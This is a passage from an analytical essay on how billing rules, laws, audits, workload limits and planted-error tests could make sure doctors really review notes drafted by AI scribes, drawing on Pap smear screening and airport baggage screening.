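These contract terms are part of a wider set of proposals that Dai and colleagues published in December 2025. The proposal most relevant to unread notes is that doctors must still author their records. Under the proposals, health systems would disable any feature that accepts AI text automatically, require doctors to actively review diagnoses and the parts of the note that affect billing, and check samples of signed notes against recordings.

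Concentrating on those parts makes review cheaper. If a doctor could check them in half a minute, it would cost her $1.50. If they contained half of all serious errors, the check would pay off when more than 1.5% of drafts had a serious error, compared with 3% for a full read. The check would miss a wrong drug dose or an omitted symptom unless the doctor happened to notice it. Required review can also become just another button to click, as it did with Cigna's batches of denials.

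The brief suggests that policymakers and large health systems require disclosure of AI-drafted text and certify tools that meet documentation standards. Certification could reduce the errors that reach the doctor, although the economic theory predicts that she would then read less. Disclosure would help auditors choose which notes to examine, but insurers could also use it to downcode all AI-drafted notes, which would give practices a reason to hide their use of the software.

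Dai and colleagues want doctors to tell patients, in plain language, that an AI assistant records the visit and that the doctor reviews and controls the note. A patient who has heard this and finds an invented examination in her online record has good reason to complain. A doctor who says this but doesn't review the notes has made a false promise to every patient she told.

The brief recommends that insurers and the government audit whether care was medically necessary, targeting unjustified upcoding rather than complete notes. It also calls for risk adjustment that follows patients' real needs more closely. This would address the main weakness of capitation, but the brief doesn't explain how to measure need without relying on the diagnoses clinicians record.

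Dai and colleagues mainly want to prevent a race in which providers bill more and insurers cut back, and they don't propose changing the work-RVU bonus. A doctor with such a bonus would still earn the same whether or not she read the draft, so the plan depends on audits to discourage doctors from leaving drafts unread. They haven't tested the proposals as a package.

### The rules compared

| Rule | Pressure it removes | Pressure that remains or that it adds | Strength of evidence |
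|---|---|---|---|
| Visit levels without counted history and examination items (2021) | Most of the reward for recording examinations that never happened | Reward for unsupported statements about results, problems and treatments, and for false minutes | Weak. National billing rose around the change, but nothing shows its effect on review |
| Efficiency adjustment (2026) | Some payment for time saved on procedures | Office visits are exempt, and lower fees may encourage more volume | Strong that it cuts fees, none on review |
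| Salary | Direct reward for extra visits and higher levels | Employers' schedules and diagnosis goals, and the wish to go home | Moderate in theory. The Kaiser allegations illustrate its limits |
| Capitation | Reward to the practice for extra visits and higher levels | Reward for more patients, less care and, under risk adjustment, more diagnoses | Moderate on added diagnoses, none on review of AI notes |
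| Separate price for AI work | Need to present software's work as a person's | Reward for claiming human work if it pays more, and for using AI more often | One working example in eye screening, none for clinical notes |
| Automatic downcoding | Some of the reward for inflated levels | Reward for longer notes and for billing a level too high, with the heaviest burden on small practices | Weak. Its effects are unknown |
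| Leaving saved minutes unbooked | Need to skip reading to keep up with added visits | Bonuses for volume, and the wish to go home | Indirect, from measured time savings |
| Flat vendor fees | Vendor's direct share in higher bills | Clients' demand for revenue | Theory only |

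## Ways to check that a review took place

Several of these payment rules would work better if a clinic, an insurer or a court could tell a note the doctor had read from one she had only signed. A signed statement records only her claim to have read it. Computer logs can sometimes show that she could not have read it. Workload limits can stop her from signing hundreds of documents a day, but they don't show whether she read any particular one. Checking notes against recordings and planting errors for her to find come closest to measuring review, because both methods count the mistakes she catches.

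### Signed statements and state laws

The easiest check is to have the doctor declare that she reviewed the AI scribe's note. Shryock (2026), in *Your AI scribe is saving you time*, reports growing doubt that a one-click "note reviewed" statement proves much.

Some states have made review a legal duty. In 2025 the Texas Legislature passed a law that lets clinicians use AI for diagnostic purposes only if they review all records the AI creates, in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. An earlier draft of the law, *S.B. No. 1188*, required review "to ensure that the data is accurate and properly managed". A doctor who signed a record containing an invented heart examination would clearly have broken that rule, but whether she would break the final one depends on the board's standards. Offenders face fines, and repeat offenders can lose their licences, according to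 *Texas physicians must disclose use of AI under new state rules*, published by the malpractice insurer TMLT. The law may not cover an AI scribe that only writes up the conversation, but it probably covers one that suggests diagnoses.

In the same year, Illinois passed the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which aims to ensure that qualified professionals deliver therapy. It bars therapists from using AI to generate treatment plans or recommendations "without review and approval", according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025). The state's professional regulator can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation, according to Baker Donelson's *Illinois Passes Extensive Law Regulating AI in Behavioral Health*. Because therapists bill by the length of the session, they generally earn nothing for reading a drafted plan afterwards.

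California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, requires clinics that use generative AI to write messages about a patient's health to disclose this in the message and explain how to reach a person. A clinic can leave out the disclosure if a licensed clinician has read and reviewed the message.

That exemption gives a clinician the same benefit for claiming a review as for doing one. Suppose a doctor receives 30 drafted replies a day and takes half a minute to read each. That is 15 minutes a day, worth $45 at the $3 a minute used earlier. She could honestly send the replies unread with the disclosure. But if she clicks "reviewed" without reading them, she saves the 15 minutes and her patients see the same unlabelled messages they would see after a real review. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens. Requiring the disclosure on every AI draft would remove the reason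 to claim a false review, but it would also remove the reward for an honest one. California could instead allow the exemption only if a log shows that the clinician had the message open long enough to read it.

### Malpractice liability

A patient harmed by an error in a note may sue for malpractice. According to Shryock, the physician who signed the note is liable in nearly every scenario, not the software vendor. Legal commentators apply the "captain of the ship" doctrine, which makes the physician in charge responsible for errors she could have caught. On this view, she vouches for the note by signing it electronically. Vendors' contracts also usually limit what the vendors owe for mistakes.

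Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang (2025), in *Beyond human ears*, describe liability for AI scribes' errors as unresolved, and the Royal Australian College of Surgeons has asked for clearer law. The doctor is the obvious person to sue, but courts have yet to settle how doctors, their employers and vendors should share the loss. Bill Satterwhite, a physician and lawyer, told Brady in September 2026 that there were no public malpractice cases tied to AI scribes, but added, "that doesn't mean there are zero".

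Transcription errors from older dictation software show how such a case could arise. Topaz and colleagues describe a note that read "no vascular flow" instead of "normal vascular flow", which led to an unnecessary procedure. Another error gave the wrong location for a tumour, and the surgeon operated on the wrong site. The harm in such cases comes when somebody relies on the note.

The threat of a lawsuit gives doctors a reason to read the notes they sign, but lawsuits cover only the few notes that patients can connect to an injury. In such a case, a false attestation could hurt the doctor. If a log shows that she signed a note three seconds after opening it, a jury that sees her statement of review may doubt the rest of her chart. Logs could also clear a careful doctor, but a clinic that fears what its logs would reveal has a reason not to keep them.

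### Reading time and edits

A clinic could list the notes that a doctor signed too quickly to have read, and ask her about them. This check works best while doctors have no reason to get around it, because a doctor who knows that the clinic flags notes signed in under 30 seconds can open a draft, answer a message on her phone and sign after 40 seconds.

Rewarding edits would be worse. Suppose a clinic pays $1 for each note in which the doctor changes at least 5% of the words. In a 400-word draft, she can reach the required 20 by replacing "the patient" with "she" in ten places, since each replacement deletes two words. With find-and-replace, this takes about ten seconds, worth 50 cents of her time, while reading the note would cost her $6. Similarly, some participants in the photograph experiment claimed a bonus for independent work and then gave the software's answer.

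Such edits would also be hard to spot, because most of the clinicians Guo, Hu and colleagues interviewed already changed drafts to make them more professional or quicker to read. An edit rate is more informative if nobody's pay depends on it.

### Limits on daily volume

American laboratories faced a similar problem in the 1980s. Technicians called cytotechnologists examine Pap smears, samples of cells from the cervix, for signs of cancer. Most smears are normal, so a technician who hurries will usually give the right answer.

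California law barred laboratories from asking a technician to read more than 75 slides a day. Technicians could voluntarily read more, so many laboratories got around the limit by paying them for each slide, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pap Smears* (1988). Donald York, who led the state's association of cytotechnologists, estimated that about 150 technicians in the Los Angeles area worked two jobs and averaged 150 to 250 slides a day. He said technicians found the extra money hard to turn down and could persuade themselves that their work was still good.

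In November 1987, the *Wall Street Journal* published an exposé of "Pap mills" whose screeners had an incentive to rush. Paxton (2010), in *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, credits it with opening the way to the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988, the federal law behind today's screening limit. The Virginia Board of Health Professions' *Review of Need to Regulate Cytotechnologists and Cytotechnicians in Virginia* (1989) reproduces a February 1988 resolution in which state legislators cited the exposé and complained that the industry pays for piece work.

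In 1990 the Los Angeles Times' *Biomed Firms Race to Improve Pap Smear Tests* gave the federal limit as 80 slides a day. The current rule, according to the text on OMB.report, allows 100 in 24 hours and fewer for people who work less than eight hours, so a technician who screens for four hours may read 50. Roberson (2012) quotes a provision that describes 100 as an "absolute maximum" and forbids laboratories to use it as a target. Some states have stricter limits, such as New York, where the limit has been 80 Pap smears. The Wadsworth Center (2026), the state's public health laboratory, was revising that limit in August. The federal limit applies to what each person reads, so a technician may not exceed it by volunteering for extra slides.

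There is little evidence that the limit made screening more accurate. Ann Moriarty, a cytopathologist, told Paxton that the original numbers had no scientific backing, but she considers workload limits one of the key reasons that quality has improved since 1988. The law also introduced other checks in the same period, and nobody compared similar laboratories with and without a limit. Regulators did enforce the new rules, closing 10 cytology laboratories between 1992 and 1994, according to the CDC, the US public health agency, but these were less than 1% of the certified total. Laboratories do a poor job of enforcing the limit themselves. Robert Bredt, who inspects them, told Paxton that he had never seen one catch a technician exceeding it.

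Deschênes and colleagues (2008) followed one laboratory's screening for eight months and found no link between technicians' daily workload and the share of abnormal slides they caught. But Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010), in *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day*, pushed technicians beyond their usual pace and found that accuracy fell as they sped up. Both results could be right if workload matters mainly at high speeds.

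The second study also resembles the review of AI drafts. A machine selected 22 areas of each slide for a technician to check. If she saw nothing wrong there, she could report the slide as normal. Otherwise, she had to examine all of it. The researchers asked three technicians to work at their usual speed, then as fast as they felt was safe, and then about 15% faster. Their average rose from 87 to 118 slides a day, and the time per slide fell from 5.0 minutes to 3.7. The share of slides they examined in full fell from 25.2% to 20.1%.

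The share of slides the technicians reported as abnormal fell from 10.4% to 8.3%, according to the paper's summary, although the three technicians' counts give 8.6%. They said they ignored subtle signs that would normally have prompted a full examination. The researchers set no quota, but the technicians set their own, and two used a timer. The study had only three participants, and because the fastest phase always came last, fatigue may explain part of the decline.

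Regulators had allowed up to 200 slides a day with this machine, partly on the basis of extrapolated speeds. One technician's rate of 230 a day was extrapolated from an average of 4.5 hours of screening. In 2011 the American Society of Cytopathology recommended a laboratory average of at most 70 slides a day, counting a slide as half if the technician looks only at the machine's selections, according to Elsheikh (2015). Doubling the allowance risked losing the accuracy the machine had added. An employer that adds patient visits because an AI scribe saves time takes a similar risk.

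A daily limit wouldn't work well for most doctors' notes. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would never reach 100, and a limit low enough to matter would reduce the number of patients she could see. A limit of 100 would suit insurers' reviewers much better. Cigna's doctors signed more than 300,000 denials in two months. At 100 a day, each doctor could have signed about 4,200 in that time, so the company would have needed about 71 doctors doing nothing else. The doctor who denied 121,000 claims would have needed 1,210 working days, or about five years. The limit would remove most of the saving from not reading the files, though it wouldn't prove that anyone read them.

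### Audits against the recording

An auditor can measure review directly by comparing the recording of a visit, the AI's draft and the signed note. The recording shows which statements in the draft were wrong, and the signed note shows which of those the doctor corrected. If a clinic's sampled drafts contain 40 errors and 30 remain in the signed notes, its doctors caught a quarter of the errors. Unlike an edit rate, this figure doesn't rise when a doctor changes a note's style or fall when the software improves.

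Auditing individual doctors this way takes a lot of time because serious errors are rare. Physicians in the study by Taylor, Jost and colleagues found a potentially serious error in 5.3% of drafts. At that rate, a sample of 20 drafts from one doctor would contain about one such error on average, and about a third of samples would contain none. An auditor would need to review nearly 190 visits to find ten, or about 47 hours of listening at 15 minutes each. A whole clinic is easier to judge, since 20 drafts from each of 50 doctors would contain about 53 such errors.

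Auditors have to listen to the conversation rather than search a transcript for matching words. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a test by Sebastian Fox and colleagues, who ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. In one consultation, a clinician suggested a thumb splint and then chose a wrist brace instead, but the scribe's note recorded the splint as applied. A search for "splint" would have found the word in the transcript and passed the false statement. Transcripts also contain errors, and Topaz and colleagues note that speech recognition makes more of them with African American speakers, so an audit that relied on transcripts would be least reliable for those speakers' notes.

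Auditors also miss errors, which can make the reviewers they check look more accurate than they are. Laboratories check the technicians who read Pap smears by having someone re-read slides reported as normal. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* reports that this second reading finds only about 30% of the missed abnormal slides. If a technician catches 80 of 100 abnormal slides and a colleague finds 6 of the 20 she missed, the laboratory knows of 86 abnormal slides and credits her with catching 93% of them, although she caught only 80% of the total. A clinic could test its auditors by including some notes with known errors in their samples.

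A successful audit also makes edit logs more useful. If it shows that 10% of a clinic's drafts contain an invented statement, and a doctor removes one from only 1% of her drafts, she is probably not reviewing all of them, unless the software works unusually well for her visits. Similarly, the American Society of Cytopathology recommends that technicians fully examine at least 15% of machine-screened slides, or twice the share that turn out to be abnormal, whichever is greater.

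These checks depend on having the recording. The network that Aslim and colleagues studied keeps its recordings for 30 days, so an auditor who looks into a complaint or an unusual bill three months later has no recording to compare with the note. A clinic could keep a random 2% of recordings for a year, or 60 for a doctor with 3,000 visits a year, and delete the rest on schedule. If the software chose the visits only after the doctor had signed the notes, she couldn't read just those notes carefully.

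Keeping recordings longer also puts patients' privacy at risk. In *Before AI scribes become mandatory, medicine should look at the black box*, Lewis (2026) calls for rules that protect patients' privacy and their control over recordings. Shryock reports that patients in California have filed proposed class actions accusing the health systems Sharp HealthCare, Sutter Health and MemorialCare of recording visits without consent. A clinic that keeps audio for audits should tell patients so when it asks for their consent.

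### Planted errors

Airport security officers also look for things that almost never appear, which people tend to miss more often. Many airports therefore insert stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags. The officers regularly learn how many they caught. At many airports under EU rules, officers who catch too few must retrain and pass a test before they return to work, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*.

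At the European airport in the study, officers caught an average of 88% of the planted threats, but the paper didn't test whether planting threats helps them find real ones. The researchers also asked 51 officers to rate a sample of 600 planted images. The officers judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. This share was 65% for threats among loose items in a tray and 8% for threats in bags. Officers who learn to recognise the fakes could score well and still miss a real bomb. The researchers think the method still serves its purpose, because most of the images looked realistic.

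A clinic could do the same with AI drafts. Suppose the software plants ten errors in each doctor's drafts over three months. A doctor who reads every note has an 80% chance of catching each error, and one who reads half her notes equally carefully has a 40% chance. If the catches are independent, the probability of catching exactly *k* of the ten is C(10, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(10 − *k*), where *p* is the doctor's chance of catching each error and C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* errors from ten. The probability of catching five or fewer is then 83% for the doctor who reads half her notes and 3% for the doctor who reads them all. A clinic that flags everyone who catches five or fewer would identify most doctors who read only half their notes and wrongly flag few who read them all.

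The 80% and 40% are assumptions, but Deschênes and colleagues measured similar figures for Pap smears. Technicians who examined slides fully caught 82.2% of the abnormal ones, and those who looked quickly caught 41.9%. A doctor who skims every note could therefore also get a low score.

The fewer half-readers a clinic has, the less it can trust a flag. If 20 of 100 doctors read only half their notes, the test would flag about 17 of them and 3 full readers. If only 5 did, it would flag about 4 of them and 3 full readers, so nearly half the flags would be wrong. With 20 planted errors and a cut-off of 12, the test would flag 98% of half-readers and only 3% of full readers. A clinic should therefore respond to a first flag by planting more errors before it considers discipline.

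Planted errors could also restore the incentive to read, which weakens as software improves. In the earlier calculation, reading cost the doctor $6 a note and saved her only $2 at a 1% rate of serious errors. Forty planted errors a year would appear in 1.3% of 3,000 notes. If each one she missed cost her $300, for instance as 100 minutes of retraining, reading would save her another $4 a note, enough to break even. That $4 would not shrink as the software improved, which is why Yin, Su and Li recommend paying reviewers for catching planted errors rather than for accuracy.

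A planted error could harm a patient if it reached a real chart. A false penicillin allergy might lead another doctor to choose a worse antibiotic. The software should keep a clean copy of the draft, and when the doctor signs, it should remove any planted sentence she missed and show her the correction. Until then, it should hold the note back from patients, pharmacies, billing staff and other clinicians. It should never plant errors about allergies, drug doses or the side of the body for an operation, or plant any errors in urgent notes that colleagues may need before she signs.

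An invented normal heart examination would be more suitable, because the doctor knows whether she listened to the heart and nobody would act on the sentence in the moments before the software removed it. A clinic could reuse real mistakes that its doctors have already corrected in other drafts, to avoid the artificial look of some airport images.

Software can't automatically remove a planted error once the text has left the program. Some of the Swedish clinicians whom Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues described moved drafts into the medical record and edited them there, where a planted error could stay permanently. A clinic could safely plant errors only if the scribe and the record system were one program, or if the software blocked copying from drafts that contained them.

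No published study appears to have planted errors in working clinicians' notes. A health system could first try this with acted visits, where there is no real chart to damage, but doctors who knew it was a test would probably read more carefully than usual.
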